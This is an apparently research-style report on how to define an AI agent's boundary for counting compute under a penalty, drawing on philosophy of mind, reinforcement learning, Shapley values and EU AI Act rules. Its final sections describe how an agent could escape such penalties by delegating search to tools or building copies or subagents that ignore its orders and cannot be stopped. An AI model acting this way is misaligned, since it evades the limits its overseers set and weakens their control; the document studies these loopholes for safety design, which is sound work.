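Physics has frame-dependent quantities that nobody considers arbitrary. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometers an hour relative to the track, but anybody who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. Abel and colleagues give no such conversion for agency. Compute totals can be converted, since the count of 1,010 units for the model and solver exceeds the count of 10 for the model alone by exactly the solver's 1,000. Two engineers who state their boundaries will therefore agree about every physical fact, but they may still disagree about which total to count against the agent, and no measurement can settle that.

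The boundary also differs from the other three conditions. Changing what counts as a goal changes the verdict on the same thermostat, while changing the boundary changes which object the verdict is about. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and reply that their case doesn't depend on the boundary, because the other three conditions also vary with the frame. That is a fair answer about agency, but it doesn't apply to compute. Whether the model has goals makes no difference to the number of steps it took, so the total depends on the boundary alone. This dependence is rather ordinary, in the same way that what a household earns and what one parent earns are different questions with different answers.

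The same 2009 definition raises a more direct challenge. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that an infinite regress follows if an outside agent has to define the difference between a system and its surroundings. That agent would presumably need another agent to define it, and so on. This is a good objection to the idea that drawing a line around something makes it an agent, but a weaker one to the claim that measurements depend on where the line is drawn, since a surveyor can measure a field without anyone having measured the surveyor first.

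The regress would stop if systems set their own boundaries. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on the Markov blanket debate, comes close to this view. It argues that a thinker who wants to know the consequences of its actions has to represent its own boundary, which makes the blanket depend on the observer. Whatever its merits as psychology, this would be a poor basis for a compute penalty. A model that regarded its solver as a mere tool would be penalized for 10 units, and it could reduce its penalty by changing its view of itself.

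### Several boundaries, all of them real

Bruineberg and colleagues criticized Markov blankets for failing to supply a single principled boundary. In *What realism about agents requires*, a commentary published alongside their paper, the philosopher Mark Sprevak replies that this is the wrong standard. Agents nest inside one another and their boundaries cross. People, groups, nations, brain regions and single cells may all count as agents from one perspective or another, so a general theory of agents that produced just one boundary would be suspect. On his view, we have to say what sort of agent we mean before asking where it ends.

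The extra assumptions then look less like a weakness. Friston's particle soup, for example, needed decisions about which forces to track and how strong an interaction had to be to count. Sprevak accepts that the mathematics doesn't supply these decisions, but he denies that they are matters of convenience or taste, because they settle what the question is about. People interested in different kinds of stability will find the world divided into different sets of agents, and more than one of these divisions can be real.

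He compares a blanket to an average. Strictly, only numbers have an arithmetic mean, but people talk about a person's mean coffee consumption without confusing coffee with numbers. They assume some way of measuring coffee, such as cups or milligrams of caffeine. A different measure would give a different mean, but neither mean would be a fiction.

Other commentators also defend some form of realism. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, deny that having many blankets in one system counts against the reality of any of them. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz see a continuum between boundaries as modeling instruments and boundaries as real. A modeler moves along it by adding detail about the mechanisms that maintain a particular boundary, such as how a cell produces its own membrane.

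Sprevak seems right that a boundary can depend on a question without being arbitrary, but his view is much less helpful on how many boundaries there are. If the model, the pair and the trio are all real agents, then 10, 1,010 and 1,510 are all correct totals, and a penalty can use only one. His argument does give a designer a way to defend a choice. A compute penalty is meant to discourage long searches for extreme plans, so the relevant agent is whatever searches for plans to meet the objective. That agent includes the solver and the copy, so the total is 1,510.

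This reasoning has gaps. Training also involved a long search, though for a policy rather than a plan, and the model may be drawing on its results. Applying the rule also requires recognizing a search, and there is no accepted test for that. In practice, people who need a boundary mostly stipulate one that is easier to apply.

### Eight stipulated boundaries

The table shows what counts as the agent's computation in the worked system under each of eight conventions. The entries are for the case where the model starts the solver on its own machine, the copy runs on a different machine, and one company pays for both.

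| Convention | What it counts | Compute counted |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of control | The process that picks actions | 10 |
| Program on a machine | Everything that machine does for the task | 1,010 |
| Region of a larger computation | Whatever lies in the chosen region | Depends on the region |
| Tokens | Text that the model and the copy read and write | 510 |
| Process group | The model and whatever it starts on its machine | 1,010 |
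| Account | Everything billed for the task | 1,510 |
| Model and runtime | The trained model's side of the interface | 10 |
| European training total | Work done before deployment | 1,000,000 |

### The limit of control

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treat anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and joints belong to the environment because the robot's controller can send them signals but can't fully control them. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, and the agent may know a lot about what lies beyond it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) applies the same convention to a camera, which is part of the environment even though the designer chose it.

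In the worked system, the model decides what to ask but can't set the solver's answer, so the solver falls outside. The copy does too, so the count is 10. The convention gives an engineer a clean interface, listing the signals that go in and the actions that come out. It was never meant for counting compute, and it leaves out all the computation the model delegates.

The result also depends on how strictly one interprets "control". *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) presents an experimental method in which a program acts on its surroundings and records which variables respond. An agent then trains on only those variables. In the hard version of a simulated walking task, this agent earned an average return of 842, against 414 for an agent that received every variable and 785 for one that received the correct variables from the experimenters. On the medium version, the agent with every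 variable did better, 902 to 792. Probing takes about 32,000 steps and happens once, before training.

A variable passes this kind of test if the agent can influence it, which is a much weaker requirement than being able to set it at will. The model influences whether the solver runs and whether the copy exists. If influence is enough, the count rises from 10 to 1,510, and it would also include an engineer who always puzzles over the model's answers. Since the probing happens only once, the test would also miss any tool the agent acquired afterwards.

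Even on the strict reading, the boundary can often be drawn in more than one place. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play video games and shrinks each screen before its neural network reads it. The shrinking can count as part of the environment or as the agent's own first step. Jiang shows how this choice affects the theory with a tiny problem in which two situations are equally likely, and the only available action gives a reward of 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. The program can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both.

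Suppose the situations count as two separate states. The prediction is then always off by 0.5, which makes the average squared error 0.25, and a standard guarantee says only that the program will earn at least

0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

Now suppose whatever merges the two situations is part of the environment. Then there is one state, and its reward is random with an average of 0.5. The prediction is perfect, and the guarantee becomes 0.5. The program is the same under both boundaries and earns 0.5 on average.

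Many quantities in reinforcement learning depend on where the boundary is drawn, including the optimal policy. The expected return of a fixed policy does not, and neither does the behavior of many learning algorithms. Jiang concludes that for those algorithms the boundary is only a subjective choice.

The choice of boundary matters more under a compute penalty, because the penalty depends on which computation counts as the agent's. If shrinking the screens belongs to the environment, the program isn't penalized for it. If it belongs to the agent, each screen adds to the penalty, and the program may do best to look at fewer of them. Moving the boundary before training can therefore change what the agent does, while moving it afterward changes only the description.

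### A program on a machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define the agent as a program running on a particular machine. Let M be the machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, E the environment, U the measure of success, and V the value a program achieves. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E, U),

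where Agent(l, M) is the behavior that results from running l on M. Bounded optimality asks for the best program the machine can run, and not for the best action in every situation, which no real machine could always work out in time.

With this boundary, no one has to choose a penalty for computation. The environment moves on while the machine computes, so a program that thinks for too long does worse than one that stops sooner. Once someone has named the machine, the boundary is also unique, and the computation inside it is easy to measure.

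Still, under this definition only the hardware limits search. A faster machine has a better best program, which may search harder, and the formula gives no credit for stopping at a good-enough result. E includes other machines, so the count is 1,010 when the solver runs on the model's machine and 10 when it runs on a rented server. The best program for M would call the server whenever that helped, since the call takes almost none of M's time.

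In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring adapted AIXI so that the environment, rather than a separate machine, runs the agent's program and can change it. The designer chooses only the starting program, subject to a maximum length. This is closer to a real embedded agent's situation, but it doesn't limit how long the program runs, so a very short program can search for as long as its world allows. After the start, the formalism has no rule for which of the world's steps are the agent's.

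### A region of a larger computation

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a definite place inside its environment. The environment is a computation that can simulate any algorithm and in which every site changes by the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite part of this computation, with some cells for its inputs, some for its internal state and some for its outputs.

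The region's surroundings affect it only through a layer around it. In Life, predicting a cell k steps ahead requires the (2k + 1)² − 1 cells around it, which is 8 for one step and 24 for two, so the layer thickens with each step. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the layer for some number of steps coincides with the automaton's inputs, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that sees only part of its environment. They also prove that the automaton's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state.

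They adopt this definition because they think explicit limits on an agent's memory, compute or energy are often ad hoc. An agent that is part of a larger world is limited without anyone imposing a limit. This is enough for their purpose of studying agents that have to keep learning. Their proposed objective, interactivity, measures how much an agent's past helps to predict future behavior that would otherwise be complex. An agent pursuing it can always use more capacity, whereas mild optimization needs nearly the opposite, an agent that leaves capacity unused.

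A region's computation can be counted simply, as the number of cells multiplied by the number of steps. Every cell in Life updates at every step, so a region of 10,000 cells performs 10,000 updates per step whether it contains a search or is empty. The agent can't hide any of this computation, but it can't reduce it by thinking less either. A penalty on this count would therefore affect how large the agent is and how long it exists, but not how hard it searches.

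Limiting the region's size only weakly limits its computation. Twenty two-valued cells have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, so in principle a region that small could run for more than a million steps without repeating a state.

The definition leaves the choice of region to the designer. Lewandowski and colleagues show that any finite set of cells has a boundary layer, even if the cells aren't all connected. The designer could treat the cells that run the model as one agent, or treat the model's cells and the copy's cells together as a single agent. If the designer fixes the region in advance, a program that moves will leave it, as the glider left its box.

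### Tokens, processes and accounts

Software that runs AI systems already counts several things, including tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. Tokens are easy to count because every one crosses an interface that the seller controls. In the worked system, a designer could convert the tokens of the model and the copy into compute and get 510 units. The solver doesn't read or write tokens, so this total leaves out its work and includes only the compute the model uses to read its answer. Token counts can miss other work too, which this report covers under the ways of moving computation. A model ten times as large uses roughly ten times as many operations per token, so the same token limit allows it more computation.

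An operating system records processor time for each process, which gives 10 units for the model alone. Linux can also record processor time for a group that includes a process and everything it starts on the same machine. This adds the solver, for a total of 1,010, without anyone having to decide beforehand which programs might be useful. But if the solver is a service that was already running, and the model only sends it a question, the time is recorded under the service. The copy runs on another machine and has its own group.

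A billing account can cover several machines. If the model, the solver and the copy all run on one company's account, the bill covers all 1,510 units, and the company has a financial reason to get the figure right. But the bill depends on who owns the account, so it leaves out a free public solver or one that a customer pays for, and it includes unrelated projects on the same account unless somebody separates them. The designer also has to choose which dates to count, and that choice determines whether the total includes a training run the company may have paid for months earlier.

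### The model and its runtime

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes another candidate boundary, between a trained model and its runtime, the engineered program around it. When a model writes code to solve a problem, the model breaks the problem down and the runtime does the calculation. In the worked system, this boundary puts 10 units on the model's side and the solver's 1,000 on the runtime's side.

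A designer can limit compute by putting a budget in the runtime. The model can't get past the budget by reasoning, because a program that the model doesn't run decides when to stop. The boundary between the model and the runtime is part of the running system, so it exists however the model was trained.

The useful feature may not last, because developers increasingly train models on long tasks with tools, which can move the stopping rule into the model. Companies may also sell the model and runtime as one product, and customers and auditors would then be unable to see the cut between them. Two designers who put the cut in the same place may still measure different amounts of thinking for the same task, because small changes in how the runtime formats its messages can change what the model does.

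### The European training total

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to a count of computation whose boundary is set by convention. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Applying this threshold requires a rule about what training includes. Following the Act's recitals, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models count computation used to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning.

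The worked system's total under this rule is 1,000,000 units, the part that most of the other conventions leave out. The rule excludes the 1,510 units that the model, solver and copy use on the task because they come after deployment. If the company later had the copy write training data for a new model, the units used to write it would count toward the new model's total.

Counting only training compute suits a law that has to decide in advance which companies owe which duties. Developers plan and pay for their training runs, so they can estimate the total beforehand and document it, and a deployed model can't change it. This count is nearly useless for a compute penalty, because it is the same whether a model answers at once or searches for a month.

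The guidelines also define when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the July 2025 version, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties for it if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the worked system, that is about 333,000 units. If two companies made successive modifications of 300,000 units each, both would stay below the threshold, although together they would have added more than half of the original total. The one-third threshold is a convention, and so is the 10²⁵ threshold, which the Act allows the Commission to change by delegated act.

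## Sharing out the work between an agent, its tools and its surroundings

Each convention above puts the solver either inside or outside the agent. A designer might instead assign the model, the solver and everything else involved their own shares of the work, and penalize the agent only for its share. Philosophers who think a person's mind can include tools have offered some reasons for doing this, and roboticists and game theorists have offered ways to calculate the shares.

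### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and in which he writes down whatever he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

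Clark and Chalmers's general rule, now called the parity principle, covers processes as well as stored facts. If part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking inside someone's head, then it is part of that person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers imagine three people judging whether a shape fits a gap on a screen. One rotates the shape mentally, one presses a button that rotates it on the screen, and one uses a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer would. They think the implant's work plainly counts as thought. The button does the same job and differs only in being outside the skull.

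They list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he finds automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They doubt that the fourth criterion is necessary. The internet would usually fail several of the criteria, and some intermediate cases may have no definite answer.

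The parity principle suits a compute penalty fairly well. If the solver's search ran inside the model process, everybody would count its 1,000 units, so the same search should count when it runs on a rented server. The training run doesn't count, because Clark and Chalmers require the external part to be active in the present, not just a cause in the distant past.

The four features are less suitable because they depend on how the user treats the tool. There would be a weaker case for counting a solver as part of a model that double-checked every answer or switched solvers after each use, even though the solver would have searched for just as long.

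### Pencils, rocks and weather forecasts

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. They joke that if Clark were asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, he would have to answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." The nerves that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. Similarly, always carrying, using and trusting a rock would not make it part of a person's memory.

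Adams and Aizawa think a theory of extended minds first has to say what makes a process cognitive. They suggest that cognitive states must include some that have meaning in their own right, whereas the words in a notebook have meaning only by convention. They also argue that brains process information differently from phones, DVD players and other devices. In their earlier paper, *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accept that minds could extend beyond the skull but argue that nobody has made the case for a real example.

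One reply is that Clark and Chalmers never argued from connection alone. Their argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto, and a rock doesn't do that for anyone. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. But they think it leaves open the important question of when cognition spreads across a tightly connected system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its activity means.

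Clark defends counting the notebook as part of its owner's mind by imagining aliens who store some memories as fixed pictures. The pictures do nothing until an alien retrieves and interprets them. He thinks we would still count them as part of the alien's mind, so passivity alone can't exclude the notebook. Adams and Aizawa could answer that the pictures are only material for the alien's thinking, in which case the example would not settle the dispute.

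Much of this matters less for compute. A pencil or a notebook performs no steps, so including it in the agent adds nothing to the total, and the solver takes 1,000 steps whether or not its symbols have meaning in their own right. But the distinction between being connected to something and being part of it still matters when the connected thing does a lot of computing for other reasons. Suppose the model gets tomorrow's forecast from a weather service that used 50 million units of compute to produce forecasts for a whole continent. Few people would say that the model had done 50 million units of thinking, even if it consults the service constantly and accepts its forecasts without checking them.

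### Boundaries that move

Clark's other argument concerns Markov blankets, the sets of variables that screen off an inside from an outside. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy had used them to place the edges of the mind at the sense organs and, mainly, the spinal cord, which leaves Otto's notebook outside the mind. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark replies that the blankets of living things mark "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary".

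The boundary can be drawn in more than one place because Markov blankets nest, like the agents in Sprevak's account, and Clark thinks that only our explanatory purposes can make one blanket more important than the rest. The boundary also shifts as an organism changes. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly, which moves and feeds differently, yet Clark sees a single life cycle that resists decay throughout. A person who puts on glasses gains a new sensory boundary and loses it when the glasses come off.

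Hohwy objects that the notebook would then lie inside one boundary and outside another, so several overlapping agents would center on one body. Clark accepts the overlap. He sees an agent as a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundaries, so it doesn't need one fixed boundary for life.

A penalty per unit of compute can still work when the boundary moves. The designer could count each unit using the boundary that held when the agent used it. In the worked example, this gives 10 units for a task the model did alone and 1,010 for a later task done with the solver. But this requires a rule for when the solver becomes part of the agent, and Clark leaves that to the purposes of whoever is asking.

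### Turning shapes in Tetris

The example of the shape on the screen comes from Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) recorded players' keystrokes and found that some moves seemed to help the players think.

Pressing a button can turn a shape by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds, and choosing the button takes about 200 more. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, so the button saves 500 to 900. The estimate comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes, shown side by side, were the same or mirror images.

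The players also turned shapes more often than they needed to. A shape with four distinct orientations arrives in a random one, so a player who planned before moving would turn it 1.5 times on average. The players averaged more than this, and they sometimes turned a shape within 100 milliseconds of its appearing, before they could see all of it. An early turn can reveal the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner.

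In about 1% of drops, the player first moved the shape to the side wall and back. Kirsh and Maglio think players did this to check the column by counting squares from the wall. Experts normally dropped a shape from about 16 squares up, but from about 20 after going to the wall, and the column is harder to judge by eye from higher up.

Kirsh and Maglio call a move an epistemic action when its main purpose is to reduce the memory, number of steps or risk of error involved in a mental computation.

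Researchers disagree about how often skilled players do this. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that players undid a larger proportion of their moves as they improved. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, collected 173 games from 59 players, many of them far more skilled than the players in the earlier work. The best players performed few epistemic actions under any of the five criteria they used. Under the two most lenient criteria, such actions at first became more common as skill increased, and then less common.

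Destefano and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell from a keystroke log whether a player is counting columns or has changed her mind. They don't count early turns, because thinking can't show a player the hidden part of a shape. The evidence that pressing the button is quicker than imagining the turn is fairly good, even with three players, because the gap is so large. It is less clear how much of the extra turning was meant to save thought.

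The timings also show that the work a tool saves its user differs from the work the tool does, which makes it hard to divide the work between them. The player avoids most of a second of mental effort, while the computer does a trivial calculation to redraw the shape. A solver that uses 1,000 units might save the model 50,000, and a badly written solver might use 10 million to save the same amount.

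### What a body contributes

Roboticists use the term morphological computation for the contribution that a robot's body makes to its behavior. A walking robot whose legs swing like pendulums, for example, needs less from its controller than one whose motors drive every movement. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, developed measures by asking how much the world, which here includes the robot's body, contributes to a behavior and how much the agent's action contributes.

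Let W be the present state of the body and its surroundings, A the controller's action and W′ the next state. The world's contribution is

I(W′; W | A) = Σ p(w′, w, a) · log₂ [p(w′ | w, a) / p(w′ | a)],

where the sum covers every combination of values. It is the amount, in bits, that the present state tells us about the next state once we know the action. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) The action's contribution swaps the two roles:

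I(W′; A | W) = Σ p(w′, w, a) · log₂ [p(w′ | w, a) / p(w′ | w)].

If it is low, the action makes little difference and the body and surroundings are doing most of the work.

In a simple example, a leg swings forward or back and a motor pushes it forward or back, with all four combinations equally likely. The leg keeps its direction three times out of four, and otherwise goes the way the motor pushes. A leg swinging forward is therefore certain to go forward next if the motor also pushes forward, and does so with probability 3/4 if the motor pushes back. The formulas give 0.55 bits for the world and 0.14 bits for the motor, which fits the idea that the leg mostly swings by itself.

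The next table adds two variations. Its last column shows how much information the leg's direction and the motor's action together give about what the leg does next.

| Case | World | Action | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg usually keeps its direction | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Motor always pushes the way the leg is already swinging, and the leg goes that way | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Motor either stays off or fires, and firing reverses the leg | 1 | 1 | 1 |

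The two contributions need not add up to the total. In the second case, the motor adds no information once the leg's direction is known, and vice versa, so both get zero. In the third case, neither helps without the other, and each gets full credit. *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015) addresses this by separating the information into what each source alone provides, what both provide, and what only their combination provides.

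These measures track influence, and a long computation can have little influence. If the only possible outcomes are forward and back, nothing can contribute more than one bit to the outcome. A solver that uses 1,000 units of computation to produce a yes-or-no answer therefore contributes at most one bit, and so does a coin toss that the model follows.

Some researchers measure a body's contribution indirectly, through the complexity of the controller. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-Motor Driven Models of Hopping Movements* describes a method of changing the body and measuring how much more or less complex the controller has to be. This comes closer to measuring compute, but like the Tetris timings it measures only the work the body saves the controller.

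### Removing a part

Clark and Chalmers mention a simpler test, which is to remove the external part and see whether the system becomes less competent, as it would if we removed part of the brain. The resulting losses don't directly give each part's share of the work, because they can add up to more than the total score. Suppose a model alone scores 2 on some task, a solver alone scores 0, and the two together score 10. Removing the solver lowers the score by 8 and removing the model lowers it by 10. These losses add up to 18 because the 8 points that require both parts are counted twice.

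The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this problem in 1953, in a paper on how partners should divide a joint gain. His method brings in the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds to the total.

| Order | Model adds | Solver adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 2 | 8 |
| Solver first | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

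φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every group of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in the group, and v(S) is its score. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the score gets nothing, and the shares for two games combined are the sums of the shares for each.

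### Credit for success and the number of steps

The shares of 6 and 4 divide credit for the score, not computation. The model earned 60% of the credit but did only 10 units of computation, about 1% of the total. Replacing the solver with a table of stored answers would not change the shares, a blanket or a causal diagram. If the solver used 1,000 units on a search that found nothing useful, the joint score would be 2 and the solver's share would be 0, but a compute penalty should still count the search.

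A designer could instead apply the same method to compute, using the number of units in place of the score. The solver runs only when the model calls it, so the model alone uses 10 units, the solver alone uses none, and together they use 1,010. The model's Shapley share is then 510 and the solver's is 500, because the method splits the solver's 1,000 units equally between the solver and the model that called it. The method also sensibly assigns the model almost none of the weather service's 50 million units, because the service would have used them anyway.

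Another way to count is to assign the model all the computation that would not have happened without it. This gives 1,010 units, or 1,510 if the model also started the copy. The training run is not included, because it had already finished and removing the model now would not change it. This count seems closer to what a designer wants than the Shapley share, which assigns the model only half of the delegated search.

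Removing a component to measure its share of the work fails when there is a backup. Suppose a copy of the model would have called the solver if the model hadn't, and the solver would have run only once either way. Removing either the model or the copy leaves the solver's 1,000 units in place, so by this test neither is responsible for them. The Shapley value assigns about 167 units each to the model and the copy, and about 667 to the solver.

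### The four tests applied to shares

Once an engineer has listed the parts and decided what to measure, the Shapley value gives a unique answer, but engineers can list the parts differently. The model's share of the solver's 1,000 units is 500 if the solver counts as one part, but 333 if its program and database are listed separately and neither can work without the other. This difference is smaller than the one between 10 and 1,010, but it still changes the penalty.

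Shares cover work done elsewhere without a special rule, because they depend on what each part changes, not where it runs. But they don't determine where to stop counting. If an engineer spends a week puzzling over the model's answer, she wouldn't have done that thinking without it, so the removal count includes her thinking unless someone leaves her off the list of parts.

An agent could reduce its Shapley share by involving more parties. If the model's request went through eight relay services, each of them necessary, ten parties would split the solver's work and the model's share would fall from 500 units to 100. Its removal count would still be 1,000. But the agent could reduce that count to zero by starting a copy of itself that would make the request in its absence.

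The information-theoretic measures need data from many situations in which the action and the world vary separately, and Markov blankets have the same problem. Shapley shares require running the system with different parts missing. Ten parts form 1,024 groups and 30 form more than a billion, although an auditor can estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which parts are added. Every run uses compute, and the auditor still needs a meter on each part.

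The auditor must also decide what happens when a part is missing. The calculation above assumed that the model uses 10 units with or without the solver. If the model instead does the search itself when the solver is missing, a run might take 50,000 units without the solver and 1,010 with it. The model's Shapley share is then the average of those two figures, 25,505 units, although the whole system used only 1,010. The solver's share is −24,495, because adding it reduces the total.

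## How an agent can move its computation outside the boundary

Relay services can shrink an agent's Shapley share, but under a fixed boundary the agent has an easier way to lower its counted computation. A compute penalty doesn't apply to work done outside the boundary, so the agent can have a tool, a copy, a successor (an agent built to take over from it) or a stranger do the work. It can arrive at such a plan just by comparing plans by the objective its designer gave it, without wanting to cheat.

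Suppose a search would take the agent k units of compute inside the boundary, at a price of p per unit. Handing the search to somebody else takes r units, to write the request and read the reply, and has some other cost q, such as a fee or a delay. Delegating scores better whenever

p(k − r) > q.

The compute that the other party uses doesn't appear in this condition. If k is 1,000, r is 10 and p is 0.001, the agent gains by delegating as long as q is below 0.99. Raising p makes the left side larger, so a designer who raises p because the agent searches too much gives it a stronger reason to delegate the search.

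*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats internal reasoning and outside tools as substitutes, so the cheapest mix that reaches a required quality depends on their costs. In its example, an agent that needs current stock prices makes one call to a good source and does the rest itself, because further calls would cost more than they add. A compute penalty with a narrow boundary gives the agent less reason to limit its calls, because the penalty applies to internal reasoning but not to the work done by outside tools.

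### The subagent problem

*The subagent problem is really hard* (Stuart Armstrong, 2015) describes the general difficulty. Suppose a programmer tells an AI to achieve X within a certain number of computer cycles. The AI can comply by creating a subagent that also pursues X and has no limit on its cycles. Limits on energy fail in the same way. An off switch also fails, because switching off the original AI does little once the subagents exist. Even an AI whose goal is to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents.

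A rule against subagents has to define them, which Armstrong thinks is almost impossible. He asks whether a corporation counts, or an employee, or a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. An idea that spreads through the population might make everybody the AI's subagent. The best definition he had found was a reactive intelligence that can plan, which excludes things like a falling meteor. But the AI could program its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified.

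In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong concludes that an imperfect definition encourages an AI to create subagents that evade its limits. He considers a rule that the AI's influence must vanish if the AI stops, which would give the AI a reason to build powerful subagents that undo their own work if somebody destroys the AI. An agent could get around rules about compute in a similar way. If the definition covers every program that the agent starts, the agent can send its question to a service that was already running. If it covers every program that the agent sends a question to, the agent can post the question on a public forum and read the replies.

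Armstrong's post then tries to recognize subagents by the information they process. Clippy, an AI that wants a paperclip, knows there is a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy will soon go to sleep, and a few seconds later an announcement will give the right door. Before going to sleep, Clippy can program a simple robot to open a door. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, and a robot that acts on the announcement always succeeds, so the success rates show which robot processes information.

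Armstrong next adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, a robot with a cannon has to find the guard first, and an unarmed robot has to bargain or trick its way past. By varying the guards and their competence, he hopes to build a scale of processing. The scale would run from a prepared action, such as opening a random door, up to Clippy moving into the robot and controlling it fully.

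He suspected the idea needed something more to work. As a way to count compute, it has the same weakness as the information measures for robots' bodies. The robot needs log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to pick one of 100 doors, whether the announcement gives the door's number or a puzzle that takes a billion steps to solve. And the robot with the bomb gets the paperclip as reliably as a very persuasive robot, which has to compute far more.

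### Escaping a penalty by giving up control

Armstrong returned to the problem in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a post about impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing how much power it has over parts of the world. A robot on a grid wants to reach a blue button. A red button is eight moves away at the start, and the robot incurs a penalty whenever it could reach the red button in fewer moves than that. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so to avoid the penalty the robot has to either take a long detour or build a second robot and send that down the corridor. The second robot can pass right beside the red button without penalty, because the penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could get there, and the first robot hasn't moved.

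Extending the penalty to cover how quickly the second robot could reach the red button may not help, because that robot may only be able to go straight. Armstrong points out that asking what would happen if it decided to turn makes no more sense than asking the same about a boulder rolling past.

Control looks like a better criterion. If the second robot obeyed when the first shouted "go south!", the first could get the red button pressed in one move, and the penalty would apply. The penalty therefore covers subagents that take orders, and the first robot can avoid it by building one that doesn't. The second robot still isn't completely free in this example, because if it were going to press the red button, the first robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, and the penalty would rise.

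A compute penalty that counted every process under the agent's control would have the same loophole. The agent could avoid the penalty for its copy's 500 units by starting a copy that ignores its messages and that it can't stop. That copy would pose a greater risk of a runaway search than one that obeys the agent.

### A flawed penalty that partly protects itself

Kinniment expects any compute penalty we could write to have loopholes. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* argues that a mediocre penalty may still offer some protection against its own loopholes. Suppose the agent can, at every step, take an "escape" action that delegates computation to a place where the penalty doesn't apply. Escaping would score extremely well. But at the first step the agent is still penalized for examining each option, so it does best to take the first one that is good enough. If plenty of ordinary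 options are good enough, it will probably take one of them before it finds the escape.

One reader objected that the agent would build a copy of itself without the penalty, since it wants to think efficiently but doesn't care whether its copies do. Kinniment replied that the argument is about such cases, where the penalty is poor but may still produce enough mildness to make the agent less likely to build the copy.

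The ticket game illustrates the size of this protection. Suppose one ticket in a thousand is an escape that removes the penalty on every later draw. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the agent accepts any ordinary ticket worth at least 0.8, which is one in five, so the first acceptable ticket is an escape about 0.5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.125, the agent accepts half of all tickets, and the chance that the first acceptable one is an escape falls to 0.2%. With no penalty, the agent would keep drawing until it found the escape. The penalty therefore reduces the chance that the agent escapes it, and a higher penalty reduces that chance further.

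Unfortunately, the agent faces the same choice at every step, and a single full escape ends the mildness. Thinking is then free, so the agent goes back to searching for the best possible plan. If the chance of escape is h at each step, the chance of at least one escape in n steps is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Chance of escape per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
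| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

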